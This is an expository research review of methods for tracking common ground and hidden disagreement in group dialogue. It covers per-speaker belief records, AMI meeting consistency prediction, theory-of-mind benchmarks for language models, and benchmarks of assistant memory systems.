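One response is to demand more evidence of acceptance. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract the common ground from Weights Task dialogues, instructing it to include only what all participants had stated or clearly agreed on and never to infer agreement. Under this rule, Participant 2's silence would keep red = blue off the record, but a polite or mistaken "yes" would still count as acceptance. The rule also leaves out anything disputed or uncertain, so the record doesn't show whether people are arguing about a missing proposition or nobody has mentioned it. Real agreement is also often implicit. Zhu, Jung and colleagues, in *Multimodal Common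 Ground Annotation for Partial Information Collaborative Problem Solving*, list the implicit way participants express agreement and disagreement among the difficulties of labelling the Lego recordings.

Every group in the Weights Task ended up with the correct answer, so these recordings can't show whether a tracker would detect a lasting disagreement.

### A separate record for each speaker

Khebour and colleagues suggest giving each speaker their own banks, so that a system could notice when part of the group has reached a belief that the rest don't share. VanderHoeven and colleagues also list individual beliefs as a future improvement. For the red and blue blocks, a simple version would look like this:

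| Proposition | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red = blue | Accepted | No response | Stated |
| red = 10 and blue = 10 | Doubted | No response | Stated |

The single fact bank listed blue = 10 as something all three participants believed, but the separate records show that only one has committed to it. They also leave Participant 2's entry blank instead of counting someone else's "yeah" as their agreement.

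The lists of names in the Lego study already do part of this, since they can show that two directors and the builder have accepted a block's position but the third director hasn't. But to score the rules, Zhu and colleagues worked out what the structure would be if every recorded belief were true, which merges the subgroups again.

Obiso and colleagues kept a record for one person in each of four Weights Task groups, choosing whoever spoke least. The record is a list of five numbers, one per block. When the quiet person states or accepts a weight, that number goes straight into the list. When somebody else speaks, the program updates the list with this formula:

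*a′ = a + min(β, αs) × cos(a, b) × b*

Here *a* is the quiet person's list and *b* is what the other person said, written in the same form. The cosine, *cos(a, b)*, measures how well the two match, from −1 to 1, and *s* is its sign. *α* and *β* control how strongly people react. Suppose the quiet person believes that the red and blue blocks both weigh 10 grams, so *a* is [10, 10, 0, 0, 0], and the other person suggests that blue is not 10, so *b* is [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. The cosine is −0.71 and *s* is −1. With *α* and *β* both set to 1, the formula adds 0.71 × *b*, which lowers the number for blue from 10 to 2.9. The lower number means the quiet person is less committed to 10, not that they now think the block weighs 2.9 grams.

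At the end of each conversation, a statistical model used the list to predict the final weights. It was off by 2.2 to 2.9 grams in three groups and by 7.7 grams in the fourth. All the groups reached the same answer, including the ones used for training, so a program that ignored the conversation and always predicted 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 would have made no error. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the list captured what the quiet person thought during the conversation.

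Separate banks would also fail in the Torch case if both contained the same proposition. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) shows how to avoid this. In one example, the person giving directions has two parked vans on their map and the other person has only one on theirs. The first says to go to "the parked van", the second agrees, and they mean different vans. The original annotation of these conversations gave both vans the same identifier, so it could not represent the misunderstanding. Li and colleagues gave each van its own identifier, so their separate labels for speaker and listener can differ.

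This mattered most when one name referred to two things. The two people took a name to mean different landmarks in only 1.8% of cases overall, but in 12% of cases for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, followed each of these landmarks through the conversation. In 39% of cases, the pair reached the same understanding and then lost it, compared with 10% for landmarks that were the same on both maps. A tracker that never revisited its fact bank would have missed these losses.

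A model that sees both maps may do no better than one that sees only the direction-giver's. In their conference talk, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky reported that a Qwen model asked whether the two people meant different landmarks had an F1 of 0.41 with only the direction-giver's map, 0.37 with both maps, and 0.11 with only the follower's. This is weak support for having a system reason from one person's view at a time, because the first two scores are close and the reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than from the participants. A system may also wrongly assume that two people have established whatever they could both see. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) report that some models that process both images and text overestimate common ground in this way. They compare a model to an overhearer, who can't ask what somebody meant.

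Separate records have drawbacks too. The Weights Task recordings contain 271 labelled moves, or about nine per person, and only about two of those nine are acceptances, so most entries in a personal bank would be blank. A designer could fill some of them by assuming that everybody saw the scale balance, but this works only if everybody was looking and drew the same conclusion. Filling the rest by treating silence as consent would bring back the original problem.

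To tell whether members are withholding a disagreement or haven't noticed it, a system would also need to record what each person thinks the others believe. A group of three would need three banks for the members' own beliefs and six more for what each member thinks each of the others believes. A group of five would need 25 in all.

To check whether such records are right, researchers need to ask the participants. In *Modeling Epistemic Vigilance in Collaborative Problem Solving* (2026), Venkatesha and Blanchard criticise current systems for treating convergence as success however the group reached it. These systems include TRACE, which Venkatesha had worked on. They propose recording games of Secret Hitler, in which a minority of players secretly work against the rest. After every round, each player would report what role they think each of the others has and what they think the others believe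 about them. Researchers could then compare a tracker's output with these reports instead of with public agreement.

So far there is only pilot data, and people have more reason to lie in this game than in most meetings. In one nine-round game, none of the four players on the majority side correctly identified one particular opponent. One of the four suspected this opponent in the second and third rounds but dropped the suspicion by the fourth.

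## Predicting misunderstanding from the course of a meeting

A common ground tracker has to identify what people are talking about, but nobody can list in advance everything that might come up in an ordinary meeting. In the 2010s, some researchers tried to avoid this problem by ignoring the content and looking only at how a group reached its decision. They tracked who proposed options, who took them up, and whether people committed themselves before or after exchanging the relevant facts. *Learning About Meetings* (2013) examined whether the number and type of such moves could show when a group made its main decisions. Others then tried to predict whether the members would agree afterwards on what they had decided.

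In principle, a method like this works on any subject, but it assumes that groups reach misunderstood decisions differently from well-understood ones. This assumption fails in the Torch case, where an instruction is followed by an acceptance, because well-understood decisions can follow the same pattern.

### Options, proposals and commitments

*The agreement process* (Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues, 2000) developed the categories this work relies on. The study observed pairs of students who had to furnish two rooms together while communicating by typed messages. Each student had a private budget and a private list of available furniture, and the pair had to agree on every purchase.

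In one conversation, a student writes "i have a blue sofa for 300". Nobody has mentioned a sofa before, so the student can't yet know whether this is the best one available. Di Eugenio and colleagues call this a partner decidable option, because the partner now has enough information to decide and the speaker doesn't. The partner replies that their own cheapest sofa is a yellow one for 350, and adds "yours sounds good". The yellow sofa is an unendorsed option, meaning one that someone mentions while deliberating but doesn't support, and "yours sounds good" is a commitment.

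If the partner had described the yellow sofa first, the words "i have a blue sofa for 300" would have been a proposal, because the speaker would have known both prices and could have committed. The category therefore depends on both the words and what the pair have already told each other.

Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues had originally planned to label acceptances and rejections, but their annotators could not do it reliably. In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, two annotators labelled 482 utterances. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.54 on whether an utterance accepted, rejected or put off an earlier proposal, but 0.72 on whether the speaker was offering or committing to do something.

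Tracking commitment also helps identify implicit agreement. Of 40 proposals made once the pair had enough information to decide, 25 drew a commitment, nine an indirect commitment, four a counterproposal and two no response. Indirect commitments are risky because the other partner may not notice them. The partner who committed may then think the matter is settled while the other thinks it is still open. An observer might hope to detect this misunderstanding from the order of the moves alone.

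### The remote-control meetings

To test this idea, researchers need meetings where they know what each member privately took away. The AMI meeting corpus, about 100 hours of recordings, includes some. In most of its meetings, four people played the project manager, industrial designer, user interface designer and marketing expert at a company designing a television remote control. Each team held four meetings, from the project's launch to the evaluation of the finished design, and afterwards many participants wrote private summaries of what had happened.

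Kim and Shah (2014), in *Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions*, used these summaries as the ground truth for their system's predictions. They divided the meetings into discussion points, each about one topic, such as the batteries. Two annotators compared what the members had written about each point and labeled it consistent if all the summaries gave the same decision and inconsistent otherwise. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.73. Of the 140 discussion points, 93 were consistent and 47 were inconsistent.

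This improves on the reference labels for common ground tracking because it draws on what participants wrote outside the conversation. But it captures only some hidden disagreements. The lead and the engineer would both have written "learn Torch", so an annotator would have called their understanding consistent. It would also miss the disagreement of a member who thought the decision was foolish but reported it accurately.

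Kim and Shah derived Di Eugenio and colleagues' categories from labels that human annotators had already given each utterance. They assumed that the group was still gathering information until the last utterance labelled "inform", and that it had enough to decide from then on. One of their examples is a discussion of whether the remote should have a locator, so that people can find it when they lose it:

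| Category | Kim and Shah's rule | In the locator discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Partner decidable option | A suggestion, offer or request for a response before the last "inform" | B asks whether the remote should beep to help people find it |
| Unendorsed option | An option that the speaker merely lays out after the last "inform" | B says it would need a transmitter, perhaps on the TV, and a small microphone in the remote |
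| Proposal | A suggestion, offer or request for a response after the last "inform" | B asks for someone to look into whether a small transmitter is feasible |
| Commit | An offer or positive assessment after the last "inform" | C replies, "Okay. Sure." |

C has committed to looking into a transmitter. One member could leave the meeting thinking that the remote will have a locator, and another that this depends on what C finds out. The sequence of categories would be the same if they had both understood the outcome the same way.

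The rule about the last "inform" also works only in hindsight. During a meeting, a program can't determine whether someone is about to supply another fact, which would turn what looked like a proposal into a partner decidable option.

### Comparing two explanations of a discussion

Kim and Shah's predictions came from hidden Markov models. A model of this kind assumes that a discussion moves through a series of unobserved states, which might correspond to something like "exploring" and "settling". Each state produces each type of move with a certain probability. The probability of a whole sequence of moves, *o₁* to *o_T*, is

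*P(o₁, …, o_T) = Σ π(s₁) b(s₁, o₁) × a(s₁, s₂) b(s₂, o₂) × … × a(s_{T−1}, s_T) b(s_T, o_T)*

Here *π* is the probability of starting in a state, *a* is the probability of going from one state to the next, and *b* is the probability that a state produces a particular move. The sum covers every possible sequence of states. The training procedure estimates all these probabilities from examples, so nobody has to say what the states mean.

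Kim and Shah trained one model on consistent discussions and another on inconsistent ones. They classified a new discussion by which model gave its sequence of moves the higher probability. For example, suppose each model has only one state, so the order of moves doesn't matter. The consistent model might give proposals a probability of 0.3 and commitments 0.5, while the inconsistent model gives each 0.3. A proposal followed by two commitments then has a probability of 0.075 under the first model (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.027 under the second, so the discussion is classified as consistent. Models with more states can also learn from the order. Kim and Shah tried one to five states and averaged the results, and their models also accounted for who made each move.

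Choosing the model with the higher probability assumes that the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, but consistent discussions were twice as common. To correct for this, the program should predict "inconsistent" only when the inconsistent model's probability is at least twice the consistent model's. It would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more misunderstandings.

They tested each discussion point using models trained on all the others. In this table, recall and precision are for detecting inconsistent discussions, and the false-positive rate is the share of consistent discussions that the program wrongly flagged. The first row uses four ordinary types of utterance, such as assessments and requests for assessments. Head gestures include nods that signal understanding. The last row gives the results of a program that uses no information from the meeting.

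| Input | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utterance types | 51.4% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Commitment categories | 62.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 29.5% |
| Commitment categories and head gestures | 64.2% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 31.1% |
| Always answer "consistent" | 66.4% | 0% | None flagged | 0% |

The best model flagged 55% of the inconsistent discussions and 31% of the consistent ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. It was still less accurate than always answering "consistent", which is right for 93 of the 140 discussion points but finds no misunderstandings.

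The improvement over ordinary utterance types is an improvement over a weak baseline. The version using ordinary utterance types flagged consistent discussions more often than inconsistent ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Kim and Shah report that the improvement was statistically significant, but their test compared results across five settings for the number of states, all on the same 140 discussion points. It shows that the gain didn't depend on one setting, but provides little evidence about whether the gain would appear in new meetings.

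The best model was 62% to 64% accurate in each of the four phases of the design project. Kim and Shah take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on the topic, but all four phases involve the same roles and the same product.

### How many alarms would be false

The best model's percentages correspond to about 26 correct alarms and 29 false ones, so 53% of its alarms were false. A team might tolerate this if checking takes only a minute. But the proportion depends heavily on how common misunderstandings are. If *p* is the share of discussions that end inconsistently, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

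*share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]*

In the AMI data, *p* was about one third. If it were one in ten and the model were otherwise just as good, then out of 1,000 discussion points, 100 would be inconsistent and the model would flag 55 of them. It would also flag 280 of the 900 consistent ones, so about 84% of the flagged points would be false alarms. A team that made ten decisions in a meeting would get three or four alarms, with only about an even chance that they included the one real misunderstanding.

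Kim and Shah argue that a system that catches 55% of misunderstandings could still be useful if it rarely raised false alarms, because people stop trusting a system that interrupts them for nothing. If one in ten cases were a misunderstanding, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 31% to about 6% for even half the alarms to be right.

The model would probably perform worse in a live meeting, because it used human transcripts and human labels for topics, utterances and gestures. Programs can supply some of these. Huber, Shieber and Gajos (2019), in *Automatically Analyzing Brainstorming Language Behavior with Meeter*, sorted AMI utterances into information sharing, "shared understanding" and everything else with 73% precision and 74% recall. The program's counts over whole meetings closely matched human counts, since many of the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out for a model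 that depends on the order of individual moves. The "shared understanding" label also covers remarks like "Okay yeah", which don't rule out a misunderstanding.

### Suggesting topics for a team to review

Kim and Shah (2016), in *Improving Team's Consistency of Understanding in Meetings*, built their model into a system that joined teams as they planned the response to a hypothetical emergency. The system suggested the topics that the team would benefit most from reviewing together. In an experiment with 30 participants, objective measures of the teams' understanding were a statistically significant 17.5% higher than with a baseline interactive system. Kim's thesis of the same title specifies that these measured how consistent the members' understanding was.

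This is encouraging, because the model had learned from people designing remote controls. Comparing it with another interactive system also makes it less likely that the teams improved just because a computer was taking part. But there were at most 15 teams, and the result is about the whole system, which both chose topics and got people to go over them again. Going over a decision can expose a misunderstanding however the topic was chosen.

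In the AMI data, three topics picked at random would include one misunderstood topic on average, while three of the model's alarms would include 1.4. If reviewing a topic always cleared up the misunderstanding, random suggestions would therefore achieve about 70% of what the model's suggestions did. To credit the detector itself, an experiment would have to give the comparison teams the same number of reviews, on topics chosen at random. If the comparison teams reviewed less, the extra review could explain much or all of the gain. (Other interventions in group discussions raise the same problem.)

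### Bringing some of the content back

Qin, Wang and Kim (2017), in *Joint Modeling of Content and Discourse Relations in Dialogues*, added some information about what people said. Their model identifies the important phrases in a discussion and how each turn relates to an earlier one. For example, when one AMI participant suggests a kinetic battery, like those in some watches, and another asks whether it would supply enough power, the question expresses uncertainty about the suggestion.

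They used this model with three kinds of evidence to predict consistency in 129 AMI discussions, 43 of which were inconsistent. The first was whether a discussion looked more like the consistent or the inconsistent ones in the training data. The second was the pattern of relations, such as an elaboration followed by several positive responses. The third was word entrainment, which measures how much the other participants used the same important words as the person who spoke most.

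| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 for the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "consistent" | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Single words and pairs of words | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| Kim and Shah's method | 60.5% | 50.5% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 68.2% | 63.1% |

The best method classified 88 discussions correctly, just two more than always answering "consistent" would have. Its two scores imply that it found 20 of the 43 inconsistent discussions and raised 18 false alarms. This is a better balance between detections and false alarms than Kim and Shah's model achieved, but if one discussion in ten were inconsistent, about four in five of the best method's alarms would still be false.

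More accurate labels for the relations between turns might not help much. When Qin and colleagues replaced the predicted relations with human labels and used this evidence alone, accuracy was 69.8%, or 90 of 129 discussions. Even knowing exactly who supported or questioned what seems to leave many misunderstandings undetected. Word entrainment has a more specific weakness, since the lead and the engineer's repeated use of "Torch" would have registered as a good sign.

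### Predicting private feelings

The same summaries can show how people felt about a meeting. In *Uncovering Hidden Sentiment in Meetings*, Murray (2016) tried to predict how positive or negative each of 302 private summaries would be. A program scored the words in each summary using a list that runs from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive), gave negative words 50% more weight, and took the average. It scored what each person had said in the meeting the same way.

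The best model predicted the summary's score from features such as the person's positive and negative words, their speaking time, the length of the meeting, and how often they said "uh" or "um". Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, was 0.175. Assuming people's summaries would be exactly as positive as their talk gave an error of 0.416.

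That comparison may overstate how well the model performs. If the two scores were unrelated but had the same average and spread, copying one to predict the other would give twice the error of always guessing the average. Copying gave an error of 0.416, so always guessing the average would then give about 0.21 without using any information from the meeting. Murray doesn't report this baseline. Removing all the features based on positive and negative words raised the model's error only to 0.18, so the model did not rely mainly on feelings expressed in people's choice of words.

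The summaries were slightly more positive than the talk, although Murray expected people to be more negative in private, having held back their criticisms in front of the others. This is some evidence against assuming that politeness always hides discontent. However, the participants were playing roles and had little reason to fear the consequences of speaking up. A summary is also a different kind of text from a discussion. "We decided to focus on fashion, usability, and simplicity" sounds more positive than an argument about what might go wrong, even if the writer feels the same about both. The scoring also ignored negation, so it could have counted "desirable" as positive when one participant wrote "I was not convinced myself that some of the trends were desirable".

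### Newer work on meetings

These systems date from before large language models, which can read what people say about almost any subject. The original reason for ignoring content has therefore largely gone, but recent work on meetings has mostly pursued other goals. *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026) uses 130 AMI meetings to test how well programs judge a meeting's effectiveness as it goes along, rather than whether its members understood the decisions the same way. *Exploring Meeting Dynamics Indicators Using Keyword Co-Occurrence Networks* (Sugita, Kanno and colleagues, 2026) examines which keywords occur together, to support interventions during a meeting.

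Understanding what was said in a meeting may also require background information. *OSynth* (2026) tests whether current models can recover facts such as who has taken on a task, using 238 meetings from 15 workspaces. An OpenAI system's score for identifying the right person rose from 0.49 with the least information about the workspace to 0.69 with the most. In the Torch case, the evidence that the client's code ran on Lua might have been in a file that nobody mentioned.

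Researchers also now have better data for a test like Kim and Shah's. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses DeliData, a collection of 500 online discussions in which 1,974 participants tried to solve a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person gave an answer before and after the discussion. Comparing answers to the same question is more reliable than comparing free-form summaries, which may leave out a decision only because somebody forgot to write it down. When groups of language models replayed these discussions, they overstated the consensus. Liu and colleagues question the participants directly rather than predict their private answers from the discussion alone.

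## Testing whether models can follow several people's beliefs

Nobody knows for certain what the people in a real meeting believed, but researchers can write a conversation in which they decide who hears what. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a collection of such conversations or stories, with questions about the characters' beliefs and an answer key. Researchers give the characters different information, often by having one of them leave before the others learn a fact, and then write questions about who knows it.

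### A conversation that someone misses part of

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, tested models on small talk in which people come and go. In one conversation, Kailey tells the others that she is going to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally discuss Linda's new dog, which is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are talking about, but nobody mentions the breed again. The model reads the whole conversation and answers questions like these:

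| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey doesn't know the breed |
| Who knows what breed Linda's dog is? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Does David know what breed it is? | Yes |

The model has read the part that Kailey missed, so it could easily give the wrong answer, "a golden retriever", to the first question. That answer shares more words with the conversation than the correct one, so a model that only matches words will get the question wrong.

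FANToM contains about 10,000 questions about 256 conversations that a language model wrote and people checked. GPT-4 scored 86% to 90% on the yes-or-no questions. But even with step-by-step reasoning, it answered all the questions about a given fact correctly only 27% of the time. Graduate students did so 87.5% of the time, though they answered fewer questions about each fact.

Part of this drop would occur even if a model's errors were unrelated, since a model that is right 80% of the time on each of five questions would then get all five right only 33% of the time. But all these questions depend on who heard the fact, so a model that correctly tracked who heard it should get nearly all of them right. Kim and colleagues therefore call some of the correct answers "illusory" theory of mind. When asked to list who knew a fact, models more often included people who had missed it than left out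 people who had heard it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The stories in *HI-TOM* (2023) resemble the one about Sally and Ann, but the questions go up to four levels deep, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Each question has 15 possible answers. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 99.6% on questions about where an object really was and 47% on questions four levels deep.

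*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both benchmarks, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a method called RecToM. In RecToM, the model turns the story into a list of events and works out which ones Amy saw. From Amy's version of events, the model then works out which ones Ben saw, and so on along the chain. The answer is wherever the cake is in the last person's version.

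| Model | FANToM, step by step | FANToM, RecToM | Hi-ToM, step by step | Hi-ToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 97.5% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 86.1% | 76.0% | 99.5% |

The FANToM scores are for individual belief questions, on which GPT-4 had scored 66% to 68%, so models have clearly improved. Some remaining errors would matter in a meeting. For example, even with RecToM, models sometimes assumed that a latecomer had heard the earlier discussion, especially when later remarks were related to it.

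Soubki and colleagues built the benchmark *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (2024) from real phone calls that Markowska and colleagues had labelled for common ground. Nobody scripted the callers' beliefs, so the answer key depends on how annotators interpreted the calls. Sileo and Lernould generated the items in *MindGames* (2023) from epistemic logic. A program can solve these puzzles in the same way as the muddy children puzzle, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The limitation is that everyone in these puzzles understands every announcement in the same way. Lei and colleagues did not test their models on either benchmark.

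### How many levels a question really needs

If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched somebody put the cake in the fridge, the four-level question has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, checked how often this kind of thing happens. They break a question with *k* people into *k* shorter ones: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each one, they find the latest event that settles the answer, *s₁* to *sₖ*. The effective order is the number of different events:

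*r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|*

Suppose Maya and Priya both see the keys go into a drawer, and later only Maya sees someone move them to a shelf. The later event determines where Maya thinks the keys are, but the earlier one determines where she thinks Priya believes they are, so the effective order is 2. If both had seen the keys moved to the shelf together, the effective order would be 1.

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 four-level questions had an effective order of 4, and 89 had an effective order of 1 or 2. In 85% of them, the correct answer was also the answer to one of the shorter questions or the object's real location. You and colleagues also re-examined the test used in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), in which GPT-4 matched people on statements with up to six levels. By their count, no statement in the test had an effective order above 3.

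The Hi-ToM answer key has a separate problem. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, with different instructions, and for 138 of them the two copies have different "correct" answers. A model that gives the same answer to both copies can't score above 88.5% on the full set. The highest score You and colleagues report is 87.6%, which may be close to the limit. (Lei and colleagues' perfect scores came from a selection of 400 questions.)

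You and colleagues then wrote their own benchmark, HopToM, in which every main question needs as many events as it has levels. These are the scores when models answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Levels of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
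| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 21.9% |

With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% at four levels. People scored only about 9% at four and five levels combined, but this came from a small pilot with three stories, which participants could not reread.

Two-level questions matter most for detecting hidden disagreement because they are enough to distinguish disagreement people are withholding from disagreement they haven't noticed. In two open-weight models whose internals You and colleagues examined, most wrong answers to these questions gave the last person's own belief. Asked what Maya thinks Priya thinks about the date, a model making this error would answer with what Priya actually thinks and miss that Maya is wrong about her.

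Accuracy rose when a model only had to record who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and a program then looked up the answers. With extended thinking, this method raised average accuracy at four levels to 83.2%. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered all 90 correctly. Markowska and colleagues' results similarly showed that combining people's beliefs is easy once somebody has worked out what they are.

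### Shortcuts and small alterations

A long-standing objection is that models pass these tests by recognising them. The story of Sally and Ann appears in many books and papers, so a model may have learned that the answer is the first hiding place. Kim and colleagues, citing the psychologist Tomer Ullman, suggest that this could explain earlier successes. A small change to the story can reveal the problem. If Ann moves the marble to a transparent box, Sally will see it there when she returns, but a model relying on the familiar pattern will still answer "the basket".

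Newer models answer simple false-belief stories more reliably. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. The researchers varied the names, colours and objects, and whether the model knew where the object really was. GPT-5 put about 100% on the container that fitted the character's belief every time, while GPT-4o's answers varied widely. However, changing a name doesn't change the reasoning a story needs, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a transparent box would provide. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models handle such tests more reliably when they reason before answering, though its comparison on larger benchmarks relies on published results for slightly older models.

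Models also do well on newly written stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its stories on a psychological test for children and gives credit for a story only if every answer about it is right. On stories that needed no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93% and people scored 76%. A shortcut that works for one question is unlikely to produce the model's score. The model scored lowest, 57%, on stories in which one character is wrong about what another believes or wants.

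These results suggest that the objection is now much weaker for simple false beliefs. It still applies to nested ones, where You and colleagues found low scores after removing the shortcuts.

A model may also identify a belief and then fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model to consider the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, but a designer would have to know that it needed the reminder. Larger models may not have the same gap.

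### Writing out everyone's beliefs

A model can also answer a question correctly while being wrong about what the people in the story believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Since Bob didn't see the move, he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

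To expose such errors, Bawatneh and colleagues had models write out the beliefs. In the extraction task, a model reads a short story and lists the facts, what each character believes about them, and what the characters believe about each other's beliefs. In the labelling task, it receives a list of beliefs and labels each for seven properties: how deeply it is nested, whether it is true, who has access to the information, whether the story states or implies it, what it is about, how the character came to hold it, and any special circumstance such as deception. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 labelled propositions.

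The table shows five of the ten models. The last column gives their accuracy on ordinary questions about the same stories.

| Model | Extraction, F1 | Labelling, all labels | Labelling, access to information | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 85.5% | 66.9% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 86.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0% | 78.5% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
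| Mistral Large | 53.5% | 84.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Gemma 3 came second at extracting beliefs and last of nine models on the ordinary questions, so neither score is a good substitute for the other. Models were better at extracting the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them. When labelling access, most did worse on information that some of the characters shared. This is a problem for common ground tracking, which depends on that label.

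The extraction scores look low partly because of how Bawatneh and colleagues measured them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference beliefs, and it scored an F1 of only 73% against human annotations of 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether two differently worded beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 was the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models stayed similar. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

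### Choosing what to say to a group

An AI that helps a group also has to predict how people will react to what it says. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SocialMindChange. Each of its 1,200 stories has four characters and five linked scenes. The model plays one character, who is trying to change another's state of mind, for example by making someone more hopeful without provoking a competitive colleague. It answers multiple-choice questions about what to say next, what each person will then think or feel and why, and which plan for all five scenes would work best.

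Five graduate students averaged 76.6% on a sample of the questions. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%, and the average for nine models was 22.4%. GPT-4o chose the right remark 62% to 77% of the time, depending on the mental state involved, but was right only 33% to 41% of the time on questions about the remark's effects and about longer plans.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, which is worse than guessing unless each question had more than about 24 options, so some models may have failed to answer in the required format. The models are also old. Most importantly, a language model wrote the stories and the changes in the characters' mental states, and people only checked that they were plausible. A high score would show that a model's answers match the script about what would reassure someone, which may differ from what would reassure a real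 person.

### Remembering who said what

Groups often discuss something over weeks, so a system may have to rely on stored records. Many AI assistants use a memory system, which extracts what seem to be the important facts from each conversation and discards the rest. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems on artificial workplace chats with many participants. Every question comes from a particular participant, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For instance, "token" means a piece of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design computer systems, much as "Torch" meant different things to the lead and the engineer.

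They compared five memory systems with simpler methods, including BM25, a decades-old method that ranks messages by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight. GPT-5 answered every question using what each method found. The table shows BM25 and three of the memory systems.

| Type of question | BM25 | Hindsight | HippoRAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed | 25.2% | 17.8% | 27.1% | 4.7% |
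| Terms with several meanings | 14.2% | 37.7% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Dates and times | 54.9% | 54.9% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| Facts nobody mentioned | 78.0% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 82.6% |
| Average, all six types | 43.2% | 46.0% | 39.7% | 25.7% |

Plain keyword search beat four of the five memory systems. Yang and colleagues traced most errors to failing to find the right message, which they blame on how memory systems process conversations before storing them. A summary like "the deadline is Friday" leaves out who said so, who objected, and whether somebody later changed it. For terms with several meanings, the answer was usually wrong even when a method found the right message.

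The scores would probably be higher on ordinary questions, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a search-based system had failed to answer. That selection should have lowered keyword search's score at least as much as the memory systems' scores, which makes keyword search's result more striking. But the memory systems used GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, to decide what to store, and a better model might lose less information.

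### Remembering what was agreed

A record can include a proposal but omit the fact that nobody accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without asking the user. The user agrees in one version and moves on to something else in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down in the first version and ask the user in the second.

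Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios like this and tested four models with several memory systems. Their measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs in which the assistant does the right thing in both versions. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss would be expected to score 0.25. The tested assistants scored between 0 and 0.23.

Even with the full conversation available, scores were only 0.03 to 0.14, and in 71% of the errors the assistant had the evidence it needed. Memory systems also lost information. LangMem often failed to store whether the user had agreed, while A-Mem more often stored this but failed to retrieve it. In two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had ignored were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

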